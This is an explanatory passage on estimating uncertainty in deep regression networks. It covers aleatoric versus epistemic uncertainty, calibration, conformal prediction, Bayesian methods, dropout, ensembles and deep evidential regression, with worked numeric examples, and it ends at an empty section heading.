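# Evidential and Bayesian uncertainty estimation in deep regression, and whether models know what they do not know

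## Two kinds of uncertainty in a predicted number, and how an estimate is checked

Regression means predicting a number from an input, such as the strength of concrete from its recipe and age, or the volume of a heart chamber from an ultrasound image. Deep regression does this with a neural network, a function with many weights that training adjusts to fit known examples. An ordinary regression network outputs one number per input and doesn't indicate how far off that number may be. Uncertainty estimation adds this information, usually as a variance or a range of plausible values. If the range is too wide, an engineer can order another test, or a doctor can measure by hand.

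The main methods are Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over the weights; ensembles, which compare the predictions of several separately trained networks; and deep evidential regression, a 2020 method that gets its estimate from a single network. They are meant to separate noise in the data from uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A model that could do this would flag inputs beyond what it has learned, which people often describe as knowing what it does not know. Researchers disagree about how far any of these methods achieves this.

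### From one number to a mean and a variance

Training an ordinary network means adjusting its weights until the prediction μ(x) for each input x lies close to the observed target y, with closeness measured by the squared difference. In the mid-1990s Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added a second output, a variance σ²(x). For each input the network then describes a whole bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) of likely targets. It learns both outputs by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the predicted distribution gives the observed value high probability. For one example, and leaving out a constant, the Gaussian NLL is

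NLL = (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ ln σ²(x)

The network learns to predict the variance without being given the correct values. Suppose a prediction misses by 3. With a variance of 1, the NLL is 4.5. A variance of 100 makes the error term almost zero but increases the logarithmic term, giving an NLL of 2.35. The lowest NLL, 1.60, comes from a variance of 9, which is the squared error. Over many similar inputs, the best variance is therefore their average squared error. Noisy examples also have less influence on training, because the NLL divides their squared errors by a large variance. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) calls this effect learned attenuation.

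Nix and Weigend tried the idea on 1,000 artificial examples whose noise they had set. On 100,000 new examples from the same range, 67.0% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and 94.6% within two. An exact Gaussian would give 68.3% and 95.4%. Their other test used a recording of laser intensity in which the only noise was rounding error. In that test, 94.9% of the errors on the training data fell within two standard deviations, but only 88.0% of those on new data did. Since the noise was tiny and uniform, the variance output mostly reflected the network's own misfit. Nix and Weigend acknowledged that the output combines the noise with errors from a badly shaped function.

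Even so, this variance is a poor guide to what the network does not know. If a network is trained on concrete up to 28 days old, many different settings of its weights would fit the data about equally well but disagree about concrete at 90 days. Training settles on one of these settings, and the variance it outputs at 90 days is arbitrary because no error at that age corrected it. For this reason, Kendall and Gal state that a single network trained on the Gaussian NLL does not capture uncertainty about the model.

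### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the target that remains for a given input no matter how much training data there is. Two cylinders from the same batch of concrete break at slightly different loads, and testing a thousand more will not change that. The spread may be the same everywhere (homoscedastic) or depend on the input (heteroscedastic). In Kendall and Gal's example of estimating distance from a photograph, a featureless wall should give a much wider spread than a textured scene with strong vanishing lines.

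Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in a prediction that comes from limited data or knowledge and that more data could reduce. The concrete network has this uncertainty at 90 days because it lacks data for that age, and training it on some 90-day specimens would reduce the uncertainty.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that measuring an additional feature can shrink noise that had looked irreducible. Recording the temperature at which each cylinder cured, for example, makes part of the scatter predictable. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) explain that a die roll is random only to someone who does not track the die's motion, whereas in standard quantum mechanics no richer model would reduce the randomness of radioactive decay.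 In this literature, "aleatoric" nearly always means irreducible given the chosen inputs and kind of model.

Epistemic uncertainty also has several sources, of which Haußmann and colleagues list four: chance variation between training runs, chance variation between datasets, a family of models that cannot represent the truth, and use of the model outside the domain where its data were informative. More data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty from the dataset, but not the uncertainty from a wrong family of models or a wrong domain, which requires a better model or a different kind of data.

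To put numbers on the two parts, most methods compare several plausible models of the same data. Write θ for one model's weights and D for the training data. The law of total variance then says

Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ])

where the outer average and the outer variance run over the plausible models. The average of the models' variances is the aleatoric part. The variance of their means, which is to say their disagreement, is the epistemic part.

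Suppose three models, given equal weight, predict means of 9, 10 and 11 for one input, each with a variance of 4.

- Aleatoric variance: (4 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 4.
- Epistemic variance: the average mean is 10, so ((9 − 10)² + (10 − 10)² + (11 − 10)²) / 3 = 2/3, or about 0.67.
- Total variance: 4 + 0.67 = 4.67, a standard deviation of about 2.16.

For a more unusual input, suppose the same models predict 4, 10 and 16 with the same variances. The aleatoric part is still 4, but the epistemic part rises to 24 and the total to 28. Epistemic variance should rise on unusual inputs, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it, because the models can all make the same error. If all three predict 10 and the true value is 30, the epistemic variance is zero even though the prediction is badly wrong.

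Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Users want the aleatoric part to be the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. The computed figure is an average over models fitted to limited data, so it only estimates that quantity and can be far off. The same is true of the epistemic part. They also object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities, so papers appear to measure one thing while measuring another. Their formulas use entropy, a measure of spread common in classification, but the gap between the computed figure and the one users want does not depend on that choice.

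### Intervals, coverage and sharpness

We cannot observe uncertainty directly. Each test input has only one true value, so we can check a model's uncertainty estimates only by testing whether the true values for many inputs fell where the model implied they would.

An estimate is usually checked with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value for a given input with a stated probability. For a Gaussian prediction, the 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations, which in the three-model example is 10 ± 3.55, or roughly 6.4 to 13.6. Coverage is the share of test points whose true value falls inside the interval. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) calls intervals perfectly calibrated when coverage equals the stated probability. A model is overconfident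 if its 90% intervals cover 70% of the test points, and underconfident if they cover 99%. Underconfidence is usually less dangerous, but it is still a fault.

Intervals can have the right coverage and still be wider than necessary. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, imagine a weather forecaster who knows the current state of the atmosphere, μ, and correctly predicts a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. The value of μ varies from day to day with mean 0 and variance 1. A colleague who ignores the atmosphere and always predicts a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 is also calibrated, since both forecasters' 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes. But the colleague's intervals are the same every day and are 4.7 units wide instead of 3.3. Gneiting and colleagues call the narrowness of predictions sharpness, and recommend choosing the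 sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated.

The NLL also serves as a score on test data. By the formula above, the informed forecaster averages 0.50 and the colleague 0.85, so the NLL distinguishes two forecasters that coverage does not. Somebody who knew μ but claimed half the true standard deviation would have intervals only 1.6 units wide, coverage of 59% and an average NLL of 1.31. No forecast can score better on average than the true distribution. However, the NLL depends on the units of the target, so values from different datasets are not comparable, and a single value does not show whether the mean or the variance was wrong.

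Coverage is also an average over inputs. If half of the inputs are easy and half are hard, 90% intervals of one fixed width might cover 99% of the easy cases and 81% of the hard ones, and overall coverage would still be exactly 90%.

### Right order, wrong scale

An uncertainty estimate can be used to rank predictions from safest to riskiest and, separately, to predict how large their errors will be. The table gives five invented test points for a model that ranks its predictions well but estimates the size of its errors badly.

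| Predicted standard deviation | 90% interval reaches | Actual error | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 1.6 | 1.2 | yes |
| 2 | ± 3.3 | 3.0 | yes |
| 3 | ± 4.9 | 5.5 | no |
| 4 | ± 6.6 | 6.0 | yes |
| 5 | ± 8.2 | 12.0 | no |

The errors increase in the same order as the predicted standard deviations, so their rank correlation is 1. However, the model's 90% intervals contain only three of the five points, a coverage of 60%. Widening every interval by 50% would bring all five points inside without changing the order.

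Real models can give wider intervals where their errors are larger, yet still make those intervals too narrow. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested an ensemble of five networks on seven engineering datasets, under conditions that were rare in or absent from the training data. The median rank correlation between interval width and error was 0.65, but the 95% intervals covered only 60% of the true values. The opposite failure occurs with intervals of constant width, which can be the right size on average but contain no information about which predictions to distrust, and rescaling cannot add it.

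### Split conformal prediction and abstention

If the scale is wrong, one remedy is to measure it on data the model has not seen. Conformal prediction is a procedure for doing this with a guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the common version, split conformal prediction, which works as follows for a 90% interval:

1. Divide the data into a training part and a calibration part of n points.
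2. Train any model on the training part.
3. Compute the absolute error of the model on each calibration point.
4. Sort these errors and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration points, q is the 90th smallest error. *Robust Validation* (2020) derives the guarantee from the ranks of the errors. If the new point comes from the same source as the calibration points, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ordering. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore at least 90% however poorly the model fits, although a poor fit makes the intervals wide.

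The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration points and the new point are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this condition. *Robust Validation* warns that a change in the distribution of the inputs alone is enough to break it. The coverage guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews why no method can guarantee useful coverage at every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

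In this basic form, every interval has the same width. A common variant divides each calibration error by the standard deviation the model predicted for that point, then reports the prediction plus or minus q times the predicted standard deviation. This keeps the model's ranking of points by uncertainty and sets the scale from the calibration data, which is the correction the model in the table needs.

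With very few calibration points, the rule cannot give a finite interval. For eight points and a 90% target, it requires the ninth smallest of eight errors, which does not exist, so only an infinite interval guarantees the target coverage. An infinite interval is a form of abstention, which means declining to predict when uncertainty is too high. More often, the user sets a threshold on the uncertainty and rejects every input above it. With a threshold of 3.5 on the standard deviations in the table, the model would answer three of the five cases and its average error would fall from 5.5 to 3.2. The intervals would still cover only two of the three answered cases, because abstention uses the order of the uncertainties but does not correct their scale. An evaluation also has to report how often the model answered, since a model can avoid all errors by always abstaining.

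### When the data change

Every guarantee so far assumes that new data resemble old data. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Lawal and colleagues separate cases of shift by what a method could do about them.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and target does not. If the old and new inputs overlap, as when a laboratory that mostly tested young concrete now mostly tests old concrete, the training data still contain some relevant examples. Weighted conformal prediction can then restore coverage by giving those examples more weight, provided that the change in the mix is known.

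Extrapolation beyond the training range is a harder problem. If no specimen was older than 28 days, the calibration errors carry no information about day 90, and no finite interval derived from them comes with a guarantee. The model's output there depends on how the model is built. Many networks continue in a straight line, for instance, while models built from decision trees repeat the last value they learned. The best available response is to give a very wide interval or to abstain.

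The relation between input and target can also change while the inputs look familiar. Lawal and colleagues describe a cheap air-quality sensor that engineers calibrate before December and leave outdoors through the winter. Cold weather and ageing change how its readings relate to the actual carbon monoxide level, although nearly all the readings stay within the old range. A method that detects unfamiliar inputs therefore misses the change, and reweighting the calibration data does not help.

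In a small experiment, Haußmann and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional curve with four methods, including a Bayesian network, an ensemble and a conformal wrapper around an ordinary network. All four came close to their stated coverage on test points inside the training range, but clearly departed from it when the test set also included points beyond that range. A good result on familiar data therefore does not show whether the reported uncertainty rises when, where and by as much as the error does, which is the main question in assessing each method and each body of evidence.

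## How Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles estimate uncertainty

Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles all measure epistemic variance by how much the predictions of plausible models differ. The methods vary in how they obtain those models and how much computation this requires. The estimate is useful only if the predictions differ where the data do not determine the answer.

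### The Bayesian recipe

Bayesian inference attaches a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights θ. It starts from a prior p(θ), a distribution that the modeller chooses before seeing the data. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which makes very large weights improbable. The training data D turn the prior into a posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The likelihood p(D | θ) is high for weights that fit the data well, so the posterior favours weights that fit well and that the prior did not make too improbable. To predict the target y for a new input x, the recipe averages over all networks in proportion to their posterior probability:

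p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compare this average to an ensemble of infinitely many networks. A computer can only average a finite number, M. If network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σ²ₘ, the combined prediction is

mean: μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

variance: (1/M) Σ σ²ₘ + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The first variance term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic, as in the law of total variance. Dropout and ensembles use the same formula and differ only in how they obtain the M networks.

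The exact posterior cannot be computed for deep networks because p(D) is an integral over every combination of weights. Blundell and colleagues note that there are too many weights to compute this integral numerically and that the form of a network prevents an analytic solution. Trying ten values for each of 1,000 weights would mean 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids computing p(D) by drawing samples from the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the probable settings, gives the ball random pushes and records where it ends up after each roll. With enough samples, their distribution approaches the true posterior, so Haußmann and colleagues use the method as a gold standard for judging faster ones. But each roll requires several passes over the whole dataset, which makes the method too slow for large problems.

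### Gaussian processes, where the calculation is exact

A Gaussian process puts the prior directly on functions instead of weights. The modeller chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. If the noise is Gaussian with a known variance s², the posterior for the function at a new input x* has an exact formula:

mean: k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance: k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k*

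Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k* holds those between the new input and each training input, I is the identity matrix, and y holds the training targets. The variance formula starts with the prior variance and subtracts the part that nearby data explain. Adding s² gives the variance of a new noisy measurement.

With a single training point at x = 0, the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance at distance d from the point is 1 − exp(−d²)/1.1. This is 0.09 at the point, 0.67 at distance 1, 0.98 at distance 2 and almost 1 at distance 3.

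The variance therefore rises away from the data by design, but the kernel determines the shape of the rise. Far from the data, the variance levels off at the prior value of 1. With a kernel three times as wide, the variance at distance 2 would be 0.42 instead of 0.98. For a fixed kernel, the variance formula does not include the training targets, so a function that fluctuates more sharply than the kernel assumes gets the same variance as a smooth one. Lawal and colleagues also note that the computation needed for an exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of training points, so doubling the data takes about eight times the computation. Gaussian processes are still a useful benchmark for how an uncertainty estimate can behave.

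### Variational inference, Laplace and SWAG

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(θ) and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as possible. In the version by Blundell and colleagues, called Bayes by Backprop, each weight has its own Gaussian with a mean and a standard deviation. Training minimises

F = KL(q ‖ prior) − E[ln p(D | θ)]

where the expectation runs over weights drawn from q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The second term rewards fitting the data. On its own it would usually shrink the standard deviations towards zero, but the first term penalises that. Minimising F also minimises the divergence between q and the true posterior, without requiring p(D). Each training step works as follows:

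1. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set each weight to its mean plus its standard deviation times ε.
3. Compute F for the network with these weights.
4. Use ordinary backpropagation to adjust the means and the standard deviations.

The method doubles the number of parameters, and each prediction requires M runs with freshly drawn weights. It also loses accuracy because q treats the weights as independent. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.99, so the data nearly fix their sum but barely constrain their difference. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of only 0.02. This does little harm on familiar inputs, where the prediction depends on the sum. For a new input where the prediction depends on the difference, the approximation gives about 1% of the correct epistemic variance.

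Haußmann and colleagues compared several methods on a small classification problem with two overlapping groups of points, after removing all training points from a central square. On ordinary test data, the mean squared error in the predicted probabilities was 0.047 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 0.049 for variational inference and 0.063 for a single network. But with variational inference, the uncertainty inside the empty square was classified as aleatoric, although it came from missing data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty most cleanly.

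Two other approximations start from an ordinary trained network. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss. A full description of those directions needs one number for every pair of weights, or a trillion numbers for a million weights, so practical versions simplify it. SWAG (SWA-Gaussian) continues training, records the weights along the way and fits a Gaussian to them. Both methods need little extra computation, but they cover only weights near one solution.

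### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions. Every run then uses a different random subset of units, and M runs give M predictions for the combining formula. The method works with any network trained with dropout and requires only extra runs, which explains much of its popularity.

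Gal and Ghahramani interpret dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) doubt this interpretation because a posterior must depend on the data, while users often fix the dropout rate in advance. Suppose one unit contributes 10 to a prediction. Dropout removes this contribution 10% of the time and otherwise scales it up to 11.1 to keep the average at 10. The resulting variance is 11.1 whether the network learned the contribution from a hundred examples or a million. Training can lower this variance by spreading the contribution over many units, but more data does not reduce it in the way it reduces true epistemic uncertainty.

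### Deep ensembles and cheaper versions

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks, each with a mean and a variance output. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend using five. Every network trains on the whole dataset by minimising the Gaussian NLL, but starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. The loss of a neural network has many local minima, so the networks end up in different ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried an optional step, training on inputs slightly altered to increase the loss, which smooths the predictions.

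Lakshminarayanan and colleagues first tested the method on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. Learning the variance with the NLL gave better uncertainty estimates than training on squared error and using only the spread of the networks' predictions. Combining several networks helped most far from the training points.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present the ensemble as an alternative to Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one of the candidate models is true and puts increasing weight on the best one as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which can work better when none of them is right. But the members share one dataset, so their disagreement directly reflects only the randomness of training. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) separates this procedural part of epistemic variance from a data part, which comes from having one training set rather than another.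 Training each member on a random resample would bring in some of the data part, but each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse.

Five networks also take five times the computation and memory. BatchEnsemble reduces this by having all members share one weight matrix W in each layer and giving each member two short vectors that rescale the layer's inputs and outputs. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, excluding biases. Five separate copies need 327,680, while BatchEnsemble needs 68,096. The members can also run in parallel as if they were one network. But they differ only in how they scale the rows and columns of the same matrix, which limits how much their predictions can differ.

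Even separate networks in an ensemble may turn out too similar. Repulsive ensembles address this by adding a penalty to the training loss when members make similar predictions, which pushes their predictions apart.

### Why uncertainty may not rise away from the data

The variance formula for the Gaussian process above includes the distance to the training inputs. Dropout and ensembles have no such term, so the spread of their predictions can stay narrow on inputs that were not in the training data, as NVIDIA's documentation page *Uncertainty Quantification* warns. The spread often does grow, because training makes the predictions agree only where there are data, and small differences between them increase farther away.

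Suppose five networks are trained on the strength of concrete up to 28 days. They all predict 40 megapascals (MPa) at 28 days, then extrapolate in straight lines with slopes of 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 MPa per day. At 90 days their predictions average 71 MPa, with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.9 MPa. If the concrete hardens more slowly after the first month and reaches only 48 MPa, the error is 23 MPa, about 26 times that standard deviation. The networks disagree more at 90 days than at 28, but far too little, because they all extrapolate in the same way. This is unsurprising, since they have the same architecture, training method and data.

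A better approximation to the posterior would not necessarily help. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to be robust when the test data differ from the training data. Far from the training data, the posterior mostly reflects the prior, and it is hard to predict how a prior over weights will affect the function. The variance outputs do not help either, because training never corrected them there.

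Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, measured both parts of the variance on California housing data. For the shifted version, they moved the most extreme 2.5% of values of two important features from the training set to the test set. The last column of the table is the square of their reported typical error, and the total variance should roughly match it.

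| Method | Epistemic variance, familiar data | Epistemic variance, shifted data | Total variance, shifted data | Mean squared error, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.417 | 0.03 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.03 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.226 | 0.29 |
| Single network | 0 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.29 |

All three methods that compare predictions gave much higher epistemic uncertainty after the shift, so comparing predictions can detect a shift, but the size of the estimates was much less reliable. The deep ensemble's total variance was about 13 times its squared error, while the single network's was less than a sixth of its squared error. Dropout's variance came closest to its squared error, but its predictions were far worse than the ensembles'. The predictions of BatchEnsemble's members varied less than those of separate networks,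 as expected from their shared weights, and this brought the total variance closer to the actual error on this dataset. The ensembles' intervals were too wide here but too narrow in the engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues.

On a second dataset, about diabetes, the shift hardly changed the errors or the epistemic variances. Even on familiar data, dropout gave an epistemic variance of 0.027, as large as its aleatoric variance, while the deep ensemble's epistemic variance rounded to zero. The true value is unknown, but at least one estimate must be wrong. Blørstad and colleagues found BatchEnsemble about as good as a deep ensemble overall, but they cite a 2026 study of image classification by Zamyatin and colleagues in which it did worse.

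### The fault in training a mean and a variance together

The aleatoric part comes from the variance output of each network, and the usual way of training this output has a known fault. Examples with a large predicted variance have less influence on training, an effect called learned attenuation. This is useful when those examples are noisy, but a network also predicts a large variance for examples it has not learned yet.

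Each example pulls on the predicted mean with a strength equal to its error divided by its predicted variance. Suppose the network misses one example by 10 and has raised the variance there to 100, so the pull is 0.1. It misses another by 0.1 and predicts a variance of 0.01, so the pull is 10. The well-fitted example has 100 times as much influence as the badly fitted one, so the network may stop improving where its fit is worst. Its predicted variance then includes the error from this poor fit as if it were noise in the data.

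Seitzer and colleagues described this problem in 2022 and proposed a modified loss, beta-NLL. It multiplies each example's NLL by σ²ᵝ, the predicted variance raised to the power β. Training treats this multiplier as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking it. With β = 0, the loss is the ordinary NLL. With β = 1, the network learns the mean as it would from squared error, and the pulls in the example become 10 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, both pulls are 1.

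Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025) argue in *HybridFlow* that beta-NLL can still be unstable and leaves the model miscalibrated because one loss has to serve two purposes. They propose a rival method that first trains a separate model for the noise.

### Variance or entropy

Entropy, which expresses the spread of a distribution on a logarithmic scale, can also measure the disagreement between M models. A Gaussian with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²). The total uncertainty is the entropy of the combined prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. This difference, called the mutual information, is the expected amount of information that one observation at that input would give about which model is right.

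*An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) checks both approaches against properties that a sensible measure should have. The table shows four of these properties for Gaussian predictions.

| Property | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No part is ever negative | yes | only the epistemic part |
| Epistemic part is zero only if all models are identical | no | yes |
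| Aleatoric part increases with the noise | yes | yes |
| Shifting all models equally leaves the epistemic part unchanged | yes | no |

Entropy can be negative because it depends on the units. A standard deviation of 2 MPa gives an entropy of 2.11, but the same spread in gigapascals gives −4.80. The variance-based measure fails on the second property because it compares only the models' means. If two models both predict a mean of 10 but have variances of 1 and 9, the epistemic part is zero, although their noise estimates differ. The entropy-based epistemic part is about 0.26 if the combined prediction is treated as a single Gaussian. Adding 10 to both variances reduces it to 0.02, which violates the last property.

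Bülte and colleagues conclude that variance satisfies more of the properties and is easier to interpret. Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, object that the comparison uses variance to define which distributions are more uncertain, which practically guarantees that variance does well. They prefer to measure the size of the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability. Their measure satisfies a list of properties that they adapted themselves, so a similar caution applies. The last property is also debatable. If the target is noisier, one observation provides less information about which model is right, so a lower figure makes sense for choosing which data to collect, but less sense as a warning that a prediction may be wrong.

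Variance and entropy belong to a larger family of uncertainty measures. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) derive these measures from scores that are best on average when the forecast is the true distribution. The best achievable average score gives the aleatoric part, and the amount by which a model falls short of it gives the epistemic part. Squared error leads to the variance measures, and the NLL leads to the entropy measures. The continuous ranked probability score, which compares the predicted cumulative distribution with the observed value, leads to another set. Its aleatoric part for an ensemble of Gaussians can be the average standard deviation divided by √π, which is never negative and has the same units as the target. When Fishkov and colleagues raised all the predicted variances by the same amount,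 the epistemic measures based on squared error stayed the same, most of the others fell, and none increased.

The continuous ranked probability score is a kernel score, as *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) explains. Its kernel measures how far apart two possible outcomes are. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, show that the choice of kernel controls how strongly the resulting uncertainty measure reacts to extreme outcomes and unfamiliar inputs. Different kernels had different trade-offs across tasks, so the right measure depends on the user's task.

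Entropy also poses a practical problem, because the entropy of several combined Gaussians has no exact formula. Estimating it by random sampling becomes slow when the model predicts many numbers at once. Berry and Meger (2023), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, instead compute a distance D between the predictions of each pair of members:

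epistemic part ≈ −(1/M) Σᵢ ln[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−D(pᵢ, pⱼ))]

Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance gives an upper bound on the mutual information, and using the Bhattacharyya distance gives a lower bound. Berry and Meger report that this method is up to 100 times as fast as sampling. If all members agree, the estimate is zero. If their predictions do not overlap at all, it is ln M, where M is the number of members, and the mutual information cannot be larger than this. The estimate for an ensemble of five therefore cannot exceed 1.61, however far apart its members' predictions are, whereas the variance-based estimate keeps growing as they move apart.

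## How deep evidential regression works, and what its authors reported

Deep evidential regression (DER) needs only one prediction per input, whereas dropout and ensembles compare several. A single network outputs four numbers that describe a range of plausible Gaussians, and short formulas turn these numbers into a prediction and both kinds of uncertainty. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020) introduced the method.

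### A distribution over means and variances

Unlike a Bayesian network, DER uses one fixed set of weights. It treats the mean μ and variance σ² of the target as uncertain. This gives a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions. DER uses the normal-inverse-gamma (NIG) distribution, which produces a Gaussian in two steps:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν)

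The first step draws a variance, and the second draws a mean whose own spread depends on that variance. The joint density is

p(μ, σ²) = [β^α √ν / (Γ(α) √(2πσ²))] · (1/σ²)^(α+1) · exp(−(2β + ν(γ − μ)²) / (2σ²))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The drawn means centre on γ, and a larger ν keeps them closer to it. The parameter β sets the scale of the variances. For a given average variance, a larger α makes the drawn variances more alike.

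The outputs of the method are averages and spreads of this distribution:

- Prediction: E[μ] = γ
- Aleatoric variance: E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)
- Epistemic variance: Var(μ) = β / (ν(α − 1))

The aleatoric and epistemic parts are again the two terms of the law of total variance, computed here from the NIG distribution instead of a collection of networks. The epistemic part always equals the aleatoric part divided by ν.

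Amini and colleagues interpret ν and α as numbers of virtual observations, meaning imagined data points behind the prediction, and call the sum 2ν + α the total evidence. The interpretation comes from Bayesian statistics. If an NIG distribution describes what somebody believes about a Gaussian, and m real measurements with mean ȳ and sum of squared deviations S arrive, Bayes' rule gives another NIG distribution with

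ν′ = ν + m

α′ = α + m/2

γ′ = (νγ + mȳ) / (ν + m)

β′ = β + S/2 + νm(ȳ − γ)² / (2(ν + m))

Suppose the starting values for the strength of a concrete mix are γ = 40 MPa, ν = 2, α = 3 and β = 8, which give an aleatoric variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 2. Four specimens then have a mean strength of 43 MPa and squared deviations that sum to 12. The updated values are γ = 42, ν = 6, α = 5 and β = 20, so the aleatoric variance rises to 5 and the epistemic variance falls to 0.83.

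Each real measurement adds 1 to ν and ½ to α. Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, therefore argue that there are ν virtual observations for the mean and 2α for the variance, so the total should be ν + 2α instead of the 2ν + α in the 2020 formula.

A DER network does not perform this update. It outputs the four parameters directly and does not count the training examples near an input, so whether ν behaves like a count depends on training. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a paper on reconstructing medical scans, warns that the parameters need not be the exact result of any Bayesian update and that tests have to show that they are useful. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in the survey *Prior and Posterior Networks*, point out that a single set of weights rules out the kind of epistemic uncertainty that Bayesian networks get from many plausible weight settings.

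### The loss

Training needs the probability that the four parameters give to an observed target y. For a fixed σ², averaging over μ gives a Gaussian with mean γ and variance σ²(1 + 1/ν). Averaging over σ² as well gives a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian:

p(y) = St(y; location γ, squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να), 2α degrees of freedom)

With fewer degrees of freedom, the tails are heavier. The variance of this distribution is β(1 + ν)/(ν(α − 1)), which is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. The NLL has an exact formula, so training requires no sampling:

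NLL = ½ ln(π/ν) − α ln Ω + (α + ½) ln(ν(y − γ)² + Ω) + ln[Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½)], with Ω = 2β(1 + ν)

This term fits the total spread to the data. Amini and colleagues add a penalty on evidence behind wrong predictions:

Loss = NLL + λ |y − γ| (2ν + α)

The penalty is zero for a perfect prediction and grows with both the error and the evidence. The user chooses its weight, λ. A small λ makes the model overconfident, while a large one inflates its uncertainty. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), an application to particle physics, points out that the NLL alone does not fix all four parameters, so the penalty also has a mathematical role.

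Evidential classifiers use a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution with no evidence. In regression, this divergence is undefined when ν and α are zero. Amini and colleagues tried using a tiny amount of evidence instead, but the results depended so strongly on the amount that no λ gave the desired effect.

The loss, including the new penalty, is computed only on training data, so any rise in uncertainty outside that data depends on how the network extrapolates ν, α and β. Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020) object in *Regression Prior Networks* that the penalty is zero for a network that overfits until its training errors are zero, however much evidence it predicts. They also warn that if errors tend to be larger for larger targets, the network may learn to link evidence to the size of the target.

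### One forward pass

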